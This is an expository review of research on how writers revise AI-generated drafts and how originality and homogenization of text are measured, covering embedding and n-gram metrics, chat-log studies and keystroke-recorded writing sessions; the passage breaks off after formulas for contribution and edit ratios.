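# How writers edit AI drafts, and what their editing does to the originality of the text

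## What editing an AI draft means and how originality is measured

Editing an AI draft means revising a complete text written by a language model until it is fit to send, publish or hand in. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these programs for stories, essays, product descriptions, letters and reports. Some use the text unchanged, while others rewrite most of it, ask the model for another version, or discard it and write their own.

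Much of the research on editing AI drafts grew out of a worry that if many people start from texts by the same few models, their finished texts may resemble one another, even if each reads well alone. Whether editing undoes that resemblance depends on what editors change. The answer also depends on how originality is measured, because "original" has several meanings and the usual measures all have known faults.

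### From prompt to submission

For their randomized trials, Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, built a controlled version of a common arrangement, a text editor beside a chat window. Participants with access to the model, GPT-5 mini, had 20 minutes to write a short story of 250 to 350 words. They had to prompt the model at least once and could do so up to 15 times. The software saved the text every five seconds along with the whole conversation, so each session is easy to reconstruct.

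Editing an AI draft starts with a prompt, the instruction that a person types to the model. If the person requests only a 300-word story about a difficult decision, the model has to choose the names, setting, tone and ending. The result is a default draft, the text the model tends to produce when the prompt gives little detail about what the writer wants. A longer prompt that includes a plot and a narrator produces something more specific. In both cases the person now has a full draft, a complete text that they have not yet edited.

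Next, the person reads the draft and judges it against what they had in mind. If they had little in mind, they form their first view with the model's version already in front of them. People stay close to the first text or idea they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Most of Jo and Raghavan's participants said the first draft was disappointing, but most kept working with it.

Writers could edit a draft by hand or by re-prompting, which means giving the model new or more specific instructions (make it darker, set it in a hospital, drop the moral at the end). A hand edit changes only the words the writer alters, whereas re-prompting may produce a whole new text that loses the sentences the writer liked along with those they disliked. In practice, people mix the methods. One participant combined material from two drafts and then altered the result to taste. Another asked for a redraft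 whenever the text was poor and adjusted it from there. A few gave up on the model's text and wrote alone. The session ends when the person submits the story, and readers can't tell from the finished text which method the writer used.

When a tool suggests text at the cursor, the writer decides about a sentence or so at a time, many times over, in a text they began themselves. In a chat session, the writer often decides about everything at once. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 freelance writers compose essays of about 300 words on a platform called CoAuthor. Pressing the TAB key opened a menu of five possible continuations, and the writer could accept one and edit it, or reject all five and carry on. The suggestions affected content as well as phrasing. The model contributed about a third of the characters and, in the median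 essay, about 40% of the main points.

Writing tools can also be classified by whether the tool or the writer acts first. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) does this and finds that tools that act unasked mostly continue or correct text, while those that help with ideas, reflection or revision respond only to requests. A chat window clearly belongs to the second group. CoAuthor is harder to classify because its suggestions appear at the cursor, but only after the writer presses a key.

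### Planning, writing, reviewing, revising

Most studies of AI-assisted writing use terms from the cognitive process theory of writing that Linda Flower and John R. Hayes published in 1981. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) summarizes the theory's three processes. Planning means generating ideas, organizing them and setting goals. Translating means turning the ideas into sentences. Reviewing means evaluating the text and revising it. Writers move back and forth among these processes and seldom finish one before starting another.

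A four-stage version, Plan–Write–Review–Revise, has become convenient for experiments. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adopted it because reviewing in the 1981 sense includes both finding what is wrong with a text and changing it, and different parties can do these two jobs. Older crowdsourced writing systems had already split them between workers. With an AI draft, someone who tells the model that the ending is weak has reviewed the text and left the revising to the model, while someone who rewrites the ending has done both.

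Hayes later moved away from the idea that planning and revising are separate processes. *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (Hayes, 2012) includes neither as a component of its model. It treats revising as a special use of writing, in which a person detects a problem in an existing text, plans a solution, puts it into language and replaces the old words. It also treats producing a written plan as a complete act of writing, done to help the author produce another text. Hayes was not discussing chatbots, but a detailed prompt fits that description well, except that the chatbot produces the second text. People who "only prompt" may therefore compose a fair amount, all of it before the draft exists.

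According to the same article, several researchers had observed that college freshmen, when asked to revise, fixed spelling and grammar but ignored larger problems such as organization, while experienced revisers attended to both. Wallace and Hayes suspected that the freshmen simply had a narrower idea of the task. They gave the freshmen eight minutes of instruction in what experienced revisers do, and the quality of the revisions improved sharply. If that carries over to AI drafts, a person who takes editing to mean correcting errors will find little to change, because current models make few errors of grammar, and will leave the plot and the order of ideas as they are.

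### Three senses of "original"

Rated originality is a reader's judgment of a single text. Li and colleagues had four people rate each story on seven-point scales, including one for how original or clichéd its ideas were. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge whether individual expressions made sense alone, fit the passage and were novel. The researchers counted an expression as creative only if it met all three criteria. With either method, raters compare the text mainly with what they have read before, so a rater who sees a plot for the first time may well find it original, even if forty other participants submitted the same one.

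Collective diversity is how much texts by different writers on the same task differ from one another. Homogenization is a fall in collective diversity. Originality applies the same comparison to one member of the group. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) quotes a definition from earlier work on student essays: "how different an individual's ideas are from others' ideas."

People also call a text original when the words are the author's own and did not come from a model, a book or another person. This is a fact about the text's history, and no amount of reading the text alone will settle it. (Copyright law has its own test of originality, which belongs with the rules on authorship.)

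A text can be original in one of these three ways but not the other two. Someone who writes a stock plot unaided has used their own words to tell an unoriginal story. Someone who writes a long, peculiar prompt and pastes the answer may submit a story unlike anybody else's, even though they wrote hardly any of its sentences. Rated originality and collective diversity can also move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues compared stories made entirely by AI with stories made entirely by people, the AI stories were rated more creative but resembled one another far more. Any claim that AI "helps" or "harms" originality therefore needs to specify which sense of originality is meant.

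### Similarity as an angle

To compare whole texts by content, researchers usually pass each one through an embedding model, or encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers or more. With a good encoder, texts about similar things get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow pointing somewhere in a space of many dimensions, and measure how close two texts are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. For texts with lists *a* and *b*:

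$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The cosine is 1 for two arrows in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If the program has already scaled every arrow to length 1, the denominator is 1 and the cosine equals one minus half the squared distance between the arrow tips. In that case, a smaller angle always means a shorter distance.

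That gives a number for a pair. To get one for a group of *n* texts, Jo and Raghavan first compute each text's average similarity to all the others in its group,

$$Y_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}S(X_i,X_j),$$

where *S* is the cosine or any other similarity measure, and then average these values over the group. Padmakumar and He use the same construction and call the result a homogenization score. Li and colleagues subtract it from one and call the result diversity.

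Suppose, for example, that three writers, A, B and C, each receive a full draft for the same task. The drafts of A and B have a similarity of 0.9, those of A and C 0.8, and those of B and C 0.7. A's average similarity to the other two is then 0.85, B's is 0.80 and C's is 0.75, and the group average is 0.80. If all three writers edit and the pair similarities fall to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the group average falls to 0.50. The last column of the table shows what happens if only A edits.

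| Average similarity to the other two | Before editing | All three edit | Only A edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Group | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

B's score improves from 0.80 to 0.65 although B has changed nothing. Each writer's score depends on everyone else's text, but ordinary significance tests assume independent observations. Jo and Raghavan point out that a standard t-test would understate the uncertainty, so they estimate it by recomputing the result with one participant left out at a time. Padmakumar and He used the standard test, so they probably overstate the significance of their results somewhat.

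A bigger problem is that the cosine has no fixed scale. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took random pairs from the same set of Reddit comments and found an average cosine of 0.924 with one encoder (DeBERTa), 0.520 with another (BGE) and 0.111 with a third (mpnet). A similarity of 0.80 would therefore be below the average for random pairs with DeBERTa and far above it with mpnet. Readers can compare groups within a study that uses one encoder, but they can't meaningfully compare raw figures from studies that use different encoders.

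Text length also distorts average similarity. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and then to longer extracts, up to 150 words. As the extracts got longer, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with the DeBERTa encoder and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. Only the mpnet average stayed nearly flat. The risk is greatest for studies that follow websites over years, because the length of posts changes over time. Experiments with a tight word limit run much less risk. Researchers can also check for the problem, as Li and colleagues did when they tested their diversity scores against story length and found practically no relation.

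### Counting word sequences

The older family of measures counts repeated strings of words, regardless of their meaning. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. "The door was open" contains the 3-grams "the door was" and "door was open", and "the door was locked" contains "the door was" and "door was locked". Three of these four 3-grams are distinct, so the share of distinct 3-grams is 0.75. The lower this share is in a collection, the more its texts repeat one another's phrases. BLEU and Rouge-L compare two texts. BLEU combines the overlap in n-grams of several lengths, while Rouge-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

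Researchers can also use compression to measure how repetitive a group of texts is. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) explains that programs such as gzip shrink a file by finding strings that occur more than once and storing the repeats in short form. Repetitive texts therefore shrink more. Researchers join all the texts in a group into one file and divide its original size by its compressed size. A file of 10,000 bytes that shrinks to 4,000 scores 2.5, while a more repetitive file of the same size that shrinks to 2,500 scores 4. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, found that this ratio captures much the same information as n-gram counts and is faster to calculate.

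Some papers invert the compression ratio. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) divides compressed size by original size and reports 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text. Dividing original size by compressed size instead gives about 1.85 and 1.70. The machine texts were less repetitive, but a reader who mixed up the conventions would conclude the opposite. These ratios also measure repetition within individual texts, not resemblance between writers.

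Text length also affects compression ratios. In Shaib and colleagues' comparison, a set of full news articles had a compression ratio of 2.615, while the first three sentences of the articles had 2.369. A higher ratio usually indicates less diverse text, but here it reflects the greater length of the full articles. They conclude that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable, and suggest cutting all texts to the same length as a crude remedy.

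### Where paraphrase gets in the way

If an editor rewords every sentence of an AI story but keeps every event, measures based on word sequences will show a large gain in diversity, because few of the original sequences survive. The plot is still the model's, and a reader would immediately notice if other participants had been given the same one. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows how poorly shared vocabulary can track shared meaning. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.715 when people reversed a sentence's meaning with a small edit and about 0.062 when they restated the sentence faithfully in other words.

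Embeddings generally do better, but wording still affects them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, AI revisers often rephrased a story element without changing its role. For example, one version described something as "rendering unseen" a time traveller, and the next described it as shielding the traveller from people's eyes. The average distance between the AI stories grew slightly over successive revisions, which Li and colleagues attribute largely to such rewording rather than to changes in plot.

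The opposite failure also occurs, when a change that matters to a reader barely lowers the cosine between the two versions. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about funding that "may be available". Inserting "very well" after "may" produced a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences produced 0.98. An editor who reverses the conclusion of an AI draft with a few words may therefore appear, by this measure, to have changed almost nothing.

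No fix removes all of these problems. Jo and Raghavan chose eleven measures in advance, seven based on embeddings and four on words, and looked for a pattern across them. Padmakumar and He had a language model summarize each essay as key points, then compared those as well as the full texts. Comparing key points removes some of the surface wording but relies on the summaries being accurate. Agreement among several measures is stronger evidence than any single score, but measures that share a weakness, such as sensitivity to length, can agree for the wrong reason.

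The rarity of word sequences is also no substitute for a reader's judgement. Saakyan and colleagues compared 8,618 expert annotations with how rare each expression was in the text the models were trained on. The odds that a writer judged an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in rarity. Yet in about 91% of judgements on the rarest quarter of expressions, the writer did not rate the expression as creative. Some plain phrases were rated highly, including a human author's line, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers," whose word sequences are fairly common. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* similarly reports that, in problem-solving and research tasks, texts with original ideas did not necessarily contain many unusual n-grams.

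### How much of the text came from the model

Similarity between writers leaves open where the words came from. For that, Jo and Raghavan define an adoption score, the share of a finished text that one can trace to the model's output and not to the writer's own prompt:

$$A=\frac{\text{words traceable to the model}}{\text{all words in the finished text}}$$

The procedure searches everything the model produced during the session for each run of words in the finished text. If it finds the run, it checks the prompt that led to the earliest output containing it. Words that the writer had already typed in that prompt count as the writer's.

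For example, a finished story of 300 words might have 180 words in runs that match the model's output. If the writer had typed 30 of those 180 words in the prompt, perhaps as an opening sentence to build on, 150 words are traceable to the model, and the score is 150 ÷ 300 = 0.5. Without the check on the prompt, the score would be 0.6, because the 30 words that the writer wrote and the model repeated would count as the model's.

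Jo and Raghavan count a run of words as a match only if it has at least ten words for short stories, or three for product pitches of 100 to 125 words. If an editor replaces every tenth word of a 300-word AI draft, no run of ten survives, so the score under the ten-word rule is 0 even though 270 of the words are still the model's. Under the three-word rule, the same text scores 0.9, but that rule also counts strings like "one of the" that match by accident.

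For this reason Jo and Raghavan also tried a looser version, meant to catch paraphrase, which counts a sentence as traceable if its embedding has a cosine of at least 0.85 with that of a sentence from the model. Scores from the two methods were highly correlated across the story writers (0.94 or more) and the pitch writers (0.89 or more). So the strict rule seems to rank people in about the right order, which is what most analyses need, though any one person's score could still be too high or too low. A suitable cut-off also depends on the encoder. With Liu and Shu's DeBERTa set-up, two random comments would on average have a cosine above 0.85.

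Neither version detects borrowing above the level of the sentence. A writer who reads the model's draft, closes the chat, and retells the same plot in entirely new words, with the same twist and the same order of scenes, will score close to 0. The score also misses the model's advice on how to fix the ending if the writer carries it out in their own words. Conversely, a writer who works out the characters, the conflict and the last line, puts them in the prompt as notes, and pastes the resulting story will score near 1, because only exact strings count as the writer's contribution. A low score is good evidence that the wording is the writer's own, but much weaker evidence that the story is.

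Other ways of measuring reuse have different limitations. CoAuthor records every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He know whether the writer or the model entered each character of the final essay, but such a record would credit the writer with a suggestion retyped by hand. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) uses a reliance score from interaction logs and describes it as coarse, since people can delete or change a suggestion after accepting it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) calculates three kinds of overlap with the chatbot's answers and keeps the highest. One of the three still detects pieces of an answer that the writer has reordered.

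Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, move furthest from word matching. They define "adoption" as alignment with an AI suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment, and argue that no single metric can cover all four. Their experiment also includes a control that the adoption score lacks. They asked 47 participants to write about a short story by O. Henry and compared every response with the same AI text, including responses from people who never saw it. Anyone who answers a question about that story will mention the same friends and the same twist, so some overlap with the AI text is not evidence of borrowing.

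## Chat logs: what people ask for after the first draft

A chat log records every prompt and every answer, with no researcher setting the task. Logs show what people ask for once they have a full draft, on a scale that experiments can't match. But they don't record changes made outside the chat window, where people usually do any editing by hand.

In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied English writing sessions from two sources. The first was seven months of 2024 chats with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The second was thirteen months of chats, starting in April 2023, from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The models behind both are now several generations old.

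The researchers kept only sessions in which the user sent at least two messages, so their data can't show how many people stopped after the first draft. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out sessions that involved writing, defined broadly to include emails, summaries and technical texts as well as stories. That left 250,000 Copilot sessions from about 202,000 users and 68,000 WildChat sessions from about 22,000 users.

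### The kinds of follow-up

To find categories, Mysore and colleagues grouped similar user messages by their embeddings, named each group by hand, and repeated this until no new kinds appeared. GPT-4o then labeled every user message as either an original request or one of eleven types of follow-up. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 79% of the follow-up labels correct for Copilot and 85% for WildChat. In most of the errors, GPT-4o confused changing the style with adding or removing content.

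The table leaves out the eleventh type, a catch-all. Mysore and colleagues give one frequency range for the six common types and another for the three rare ones, and they put requests to remove content in neither group. A session can count in several rows.

| What the user does | Example from WildChat | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the request with a change | Asks again for a video script, now "20 minutes in length" | 18–30% |
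| Elaborates on the request | Supplies the aims of an article after asking for help with its discussion section | 18–30% |
| Asks a question about the output | "What should I write in the subject line in my email" | 18–30% |
| Asks for more output | "Give 25 more" | 18–30% |
| Changes the style | "rewrite it in 240 words" | 18–30% |
| Adds content | "mention discussions" (in a list of an intern's duties) | 18–30% |
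| Removes content | "Remove panel 1-4 and re number the rest" | in neither group |
| Replies out of courtesy | "thank you" | 1–5% |
| Responds positively | "excellent, keep going" | 1–5% |
| Responds negatively | "Do you not understand brief? No yapping" | 1–5% |

Some messages fit more than one label. "Excellent, keep going" is both praise and a request for more output. Another user in the negative group complained that most of the suggested robot names had three syllables, which also specifies what to fix. Explicit verdicts on a draft are rare, but people who ask for 240 words or a missing topic have also found something wrong with the draft.

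### Do the behaviors form patterns?

Mysore and colleagues next looked for types that tend to occur together. They turned each session into a row of eleven numbers, one per follow-up type:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\text{messages of this type in the session}}{\text{all user messages in the session}}\times\log\frac{\text{all sessions}}{\text{sessions containing this type}}$$

The logarithm gives rare types more weight, so that common ones don't dominate the analysis. Suppose a user sends four messages, two of which ask for a style change and one of which says thank you. If a quarter of all sessions contain a style change request and 2% contain a thank-you, the two style requests together get a weight of 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and the single thank-you gets 0.98.

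Mysore and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the eleven numbers. This method finds the weighted combination, or component, on which sessions differ most, then repeats the search for further components uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If people who changed the style usually also added content, one component would combine the two. Seven components accounted for 80–85% of the variation, and they treat each as a prototypical behavior.

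That is less of a simplification than it sounds. If the eleven types were unrelated and had equal variance, any seven of them would account for 64% of the variation, and most of the components correspond to a single type. Restating the request accounts for the most variation in both datasets (about 14.5%), followed by asking for more output. One of the few components that combines types joins elaborating with courtesy replies, probably because the chatbot asks for details and the user answers "yes please" before supplying them. Otherwise, people mostly make one kind of request per session, as an average of about two follow-ups leaves little room for more.

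### Different texts, different requests

The third step linked these behaviors to what the user was writing. For each component, Mysore and colleagues marked the 15–20% of sessions with the highest scores as showing the behavior, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{behavior})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k c_k I_k)}}$$

Here *I<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the original request has writing intent *k*, such as a story or a summary, and 0 otherwise. A positive *c<sub>k</sub>* means that sessions with that intent show the behavior more often, other intents being equal. The researchers focused on links between intents and behaviors that were significant in both datasets. For each link, two researchers read the 300 highest-scoring conversations to work out what users wanted.

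People who wanted something catchy, such as a product name or an email subject, asked for more output so they could choose among alternatives. People writing scripts or fictional characters also asked for more, but usually to get the next part of a long text. People working on professional documents, summaries and technical texts tended to ask questions, to learn the facts or the conventions of the form. Those writing messages or online posts, or asking for improvements to a text, tended to request style changes, mostly to suit a particular reader.

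Users added content mainly to professional documents, messages and fiction. In the conversations that Mysore and colleagues read, the great majority of additions were things only the user could know, such as a skill for a résumé, a personal story for a speech, or a plot the user had in mind. Of the behaviors listed, this one probably has the most effect on how much finished texts resemble each other. A style change leaves the model's plot or argument in place, and a request for ten more names draws on the same model that everyone else is using. The researchers did not test this, because they measured requests rather than the diversity of the results.

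The regressions are also weak predictors of what an individual will do. They classified 61–84% of sessions correctly, which Mysore and colleagues compare with 50% for random guessing. But if only 15–20% of sessions show a behavior, always predicting "no" is right at least 80% of the time, unless the researchers balanced the sample so that half the sessions showed it. The links may well be real tendencies, but knowing that someone wants a story probably doesn't help much in predicting what they will ask for next.

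### Starting over in a new chat

Analyzing each session separately misses people who revise a prompt and start a new conversation. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) looked for these people in a larger release of WildChat. They took 275,635 story prompts, grouped those with similar openings, and linked each to the most similar earlier prompt in its group. This produced 24,291 "edit trees", each starting from one base prompt. In 94.2% of the links, the two prompts were in different conversations.

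Mysore and colleagues would have missed these revisions or counted them as new requests. This doesn't mean they missed 94% of all re-prompting, because Deshmukh and colleagues left out short instructions like "make it about a cat", which make sense only inside the same conversation.

The trees also show what people change when they rewrite a story prompt. Of 165,846 labeled edits, about 40% concerned the plot, 15% the wording and 14% the description of characters, while fewer than 4% concerned genre or tone. Unlike the freshmen in Hayes's account, who corrected spelling and left the structure alone, these users often changed the plot, although they were revising instructions and not the story itself. A few heavy users dominate the counts, and one "inferred user", possibly several people sharing prompts, accounts for 5,560 of the trees. More than two-fifths of the story prompts involved sexual,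 fetish or body-humor content, so many of the stories were probably for private reading.

### People often bring their own text

So far the model has written the first draft, but people who use ChatGPT for writing more often ask it to change text they provide. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages, one from each sampled conversation, from May 2024 to mid-2025. Writing was the most common use at work, at 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. About two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify the user's text, and the rest asked for new text.

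"Modify" here includes translating and summarizing as well as editing. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a blog post on the study, reports that writing made up 28.1% of all messages, requests to edit or critique a supplied text 10.6%, and translation 4.5%. Editing and critique therefore make up about 38% of writing messages, compared with two-thirds for all requests to modify text. The supplied text may also be a draft from another chatbot, which can't be told apart in the data from one the user wrote.

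OpenAI's 2026 update, *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, reports that people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to ask ChatGPT to complete or create something. That comparison combines writing with coding and analysis, so it can't be used to update the two-thirds figure.

Data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) estimates how many years of education a reader needs to understand each prompt and each answer. On average, Claude's answers require about one more year than the prompts, but for blog posts, academic papers and emails the gap is close to zero. Anthropic suggests this is because these prompts typically contain draft language or source material in the same register as the finished text.

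### Delegating or taking turns

Anthropic also divides conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that augmentation fell from 57% of use on the Claude site in January 2025 to 52% in Anthropic's report a year later. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* gives a figure of 53% for February 2026. These shares cover all kinds of tasks, not only writing.

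Anthropic counts "feedback loops" as automation, and its example is a user who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual version. Mysore and colleagues would label the second request a style change and treat it as collaboration. Much of the re-prompting in their table could therefore count as automation under Anthropic's definition.

In the June report, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat window and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks. In Claude Code, which people mostly use for programming and which works alone for long stretches, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. Anthropic describes the underlying requests as similar. Stronger models explain only part of the difference in how much users delegate, because a gap remains even when the model is the same. The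 product seems to affect whether people revise through the chat at all.

Mysore and colleagues found far fewer than thirteen rounds, with a median of two follow-ups per session in Copilot and one in WildChat. The difference is poor evidence that people now revise more, because the two studies cover different years, products and kinds of text. The thirteen is also a count of whole rounds, while Mysore and colleagues left out new requests.

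### Where the log ends

Chat logs don't show what people do with a draft after their last message. Someone who stops replying after the third version may have sent it unchanged, rewritten half of it in a word processor, or given up on it, and the log looks the same in each case. An adoption score can't be calculated from the log alone because it requires the finished text. Jo and Raghavan's trials, where participants also mixed several kinds of request, saved both the conversation and the story.

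The single-prompt sessions in Claude Code are the hardest to interpret because they could come from people who accept the first draft as it is or from people who prefer to edit by hand.

Logs also over-represent some users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 Copilot users and found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active ones. Individual users' habits changed very little over six months. The complexity of a user's messages rose by 6–10%, while differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as such changes. The study did not track follow-up types, but if those are equally stable, a person who types "write more" today will probably still do so next year. The ChatGPT study excludes business accounts, so it misses much of the writing people do on an employer's subscription.

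No log shows how similar the finished texts were. The closest substitute comes from Deshmukh and colleagues, who compared the first and last stories in 600 edit trees, one per user, each with at least three revisions in a row. They scored how much each story's vocabulary differed from that of the other sampled stories. The last stories were slightly more distinctive than the first, with an effect size of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no consistent change and 1 means that every story became more distinctive. The prompts became no more distinctive, perhaps because many edits swap one familiar element for another, such as a video-game fighter for Thor. Stories that differ in vocabulary can still share a plot, and the last story in each tree was the model's output, which the user may have rewritten or never used.

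## Recorded writing sessions: when writers accept, change or ignore AI text

Chat logs don't show what happens to the text after the user's last message, so researchers have built editors that record every keystroke, suggestion and paste. Researchers can replay a session to see whether the writer kept, changed or deleted a sentence from the model. The recordings cover far fewer people than chat logs do, and most come from short assigned tasks.

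The early studies recorded suggestions of a phrase or sentence at the cursor, not full drafts. Their categories still matter because studies of chat have used similar methods.

### Nine patterns in an email editor

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021), Buschek, Zürn and Eiband had 156 people write four short emails each. Whenever the writer paused, the editor offered zero, one, three or six suggestions of up to four words, depending on the email. The suggestions came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers reduced each session to a sequence of five kinds of action: typing, pressing arrow keys, deleting, dismissing the suggestions and accepting one.

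They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences. This method assumes that a person moves through a series of unobserved states, each of which makes some actions more likely than others. It estimates the states and the chances of moving between them. Eleven states fitted best, and Buschek and colleagues interpreted them as nine patterns:

- Typing: focused typing, or typing while suggestions are on screen.
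- Using suggestions: sporadic use, or dense use with several accepted in a row.
- Navigating: moving through the list of suggestions, or moving through the text.
- Revising: deleting a larger chunk, revising without suggestions, or revising with suggestions on screen.

The researchers call this result exploratory. The same person often moved between patterns within one email, so the nine patterns describe behaviors rather than types of writer.

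Writers accepted and kept a suggestion from only 14.8% of the lists they saw, and they changed about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted. Longer lists led them to accept suggestions more often and edit them less. Writers modified 26% of accepted suggestions when they saw one at a time and 18% when they saw six. Choosing among alternatives seems to replace some editing.

### When writers turn to the model

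The public dataset from CoAuthor, the platform that Padmakumar and He later used, covers 1,445 sessions in which 63 crowd workers wrote stories and argumentative essays with GPT-3 (*CoAuthor*, 2022). They accepted a suggestion 72.3% of the time, compared with 14.8% in the email study. Most of this difference probably comes from the study design, since CoAuthor's writers had to request suggestions and were told to collaborate with the system. Acceptance rates are therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the writer or the system started the exchange.

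The dataset also shows that AI suggestions can influence what writers later type themselves. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers later reused about a fifth of those names. In one session, GPT-3 introduced a "Dr. John", and the writer then built the plot around the doctor's upcoming vacation. In keystroke records and word counts, those later sentences count entirely as the writer's.

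To measure how evenly the two sides took turns, *CoAuthor* defines an equality score, where *H* is the number of stretches the writer typed and *M* the number of suggestions the writer accepted:

$$\text{equality}=1-\left|\frac{H-M}{H+M}\right|$$

Thirty typed stretches and ten accepted suggestions give a score of 1 − (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. One writer averaged around 0.45 and another below 0.1, but the average hardly changed between writing prompts. How much people use suggestions seems to depend more on the person than on the topic.

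Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ink and Algorithm*, used the same 1,445 sessions to study when writers asked for help. They cut each session into one-minute windows and calculated four figures for each: requests, the share of suggestions accepted, the share of those modified, and the share of characters that GPT-3 wrote. Sessions ran from 2 to 32 windows, so the researchers compared them with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences until they line up as well as possible:

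$$D(s,t)=\min\{D(s-1,t-1),\;D(s-1,t),\;D(s,t-1)\}+g(s,t)$$

Here *g(s,t)* is the difference between window *s* of one session and window *t* of the other, and *D* is the sum of the differences along the best alignment. Two writers who both rely on the model at the start count as similar, even if one does so for three minutes and the other for eight. A clustering algorithm then sorted the sessions into four groups.

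| Group | When writers asked for suggestions | Requests | Accepted | Modified after accepting | Characters by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More in the second half | 10.1 | 62% | 46% | 20% |
| 2 | Steadily throughout | 18.3 | 66% | 17% | 35% |
| 3 | Less towards the end | 7.9 | 65% | 36% | 18% |
| 4 | Mostly in the first half | 14.9 | 77% | 34% | 36% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that group 4 used GPT-3 for inspiration and then continued alone, and that group 2 trusted it highly. High trust fits the survey answers poorly, because group 2 agreed more than any other group that they would have written something better alone, and they were the least satisfied with the result. Some of them may have accepted suggestions unchanged because they wanted to finish. The groups are also made up of sessions, with about 23 per writer, so a few people with strong habits could account for much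 of a group.

### Back-and-forth and essay scores

*Human-AI collaboration patterns in AI-assisted academic writing* (Nguyen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) looked for a link between how people work with a chatbot and the quality of the result. The researchers recorded the screens of ten doctoral students in Finland and New Zealand, who had 30 minutes to write about 500 words on AI in education and could use ChatGPT or any other tool. They coded 626 actions, such as editing a prompt or pasting generated text, and fitted a hidden Markov model with three states: copying, pasting, and a broad third state that covered typing, editing and prompting. They then clustered the sequences of states, which split the students into two groups of five.

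The researchers call the first pattern "Structured Adaptivity". These students asked ChatGPT for content and often searched for articles while it was answering. They read the answer, pasted it into the essay, then edited it or added text of their own. They sent 21 follow-up prompts, against 9 in the other group. In the second pattern, "Unstructured Streamline", students began by pasting the task instructions into the essay and typing notes. When they used ChatGPT, they mostly prompted, copied and pasted in sequence. They later deleted pasted AI text eight times, while the first group never deleted any.

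A lecturer gave the first group's essays an average of about 80 out of 100 and the second group's about 55. Nguyen and colleagues report the difference as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic (*t* = 2.40 with six degrees of freedom) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.053, slightly above the 0.05 cutoff. With five students per group, one or two different essays could change the result. The students who prompted more may also have already been better writers or more used to ChatGPT. The study is therefore weak evidence that going back and forth with a chatbot improves an essay, and it didn't measure originality.

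In *Beyond Self-Regulated Learning Processes* (2025), students concentrating on writing tended to switch next to heavy use of the AI, and then usually returned to writing.

### All or nothing in the chat window

For *NIRVANA*, a newer dataset, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes and chat messages of 77 US college students writing an essay about automation. Their text editor included a ChatGPT-style assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The students could use the assistant freely or ignore it, and the median student sent it two messages.

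The researchers calculated two ratios from four word counts: words the student typed (*HA*), typed words the student later deleted (*HD*), words pasted from the chatbot (*GP*), and pasted words the student later deleted (*GD*).

$$\text{contribution ratio}=\frac{HA-HD}{(HA-HD)+(GP-GD)}$$

$$\text{edit ratio}=\frac{HA+HD+GD}{HA+HD+GP+GD}$$

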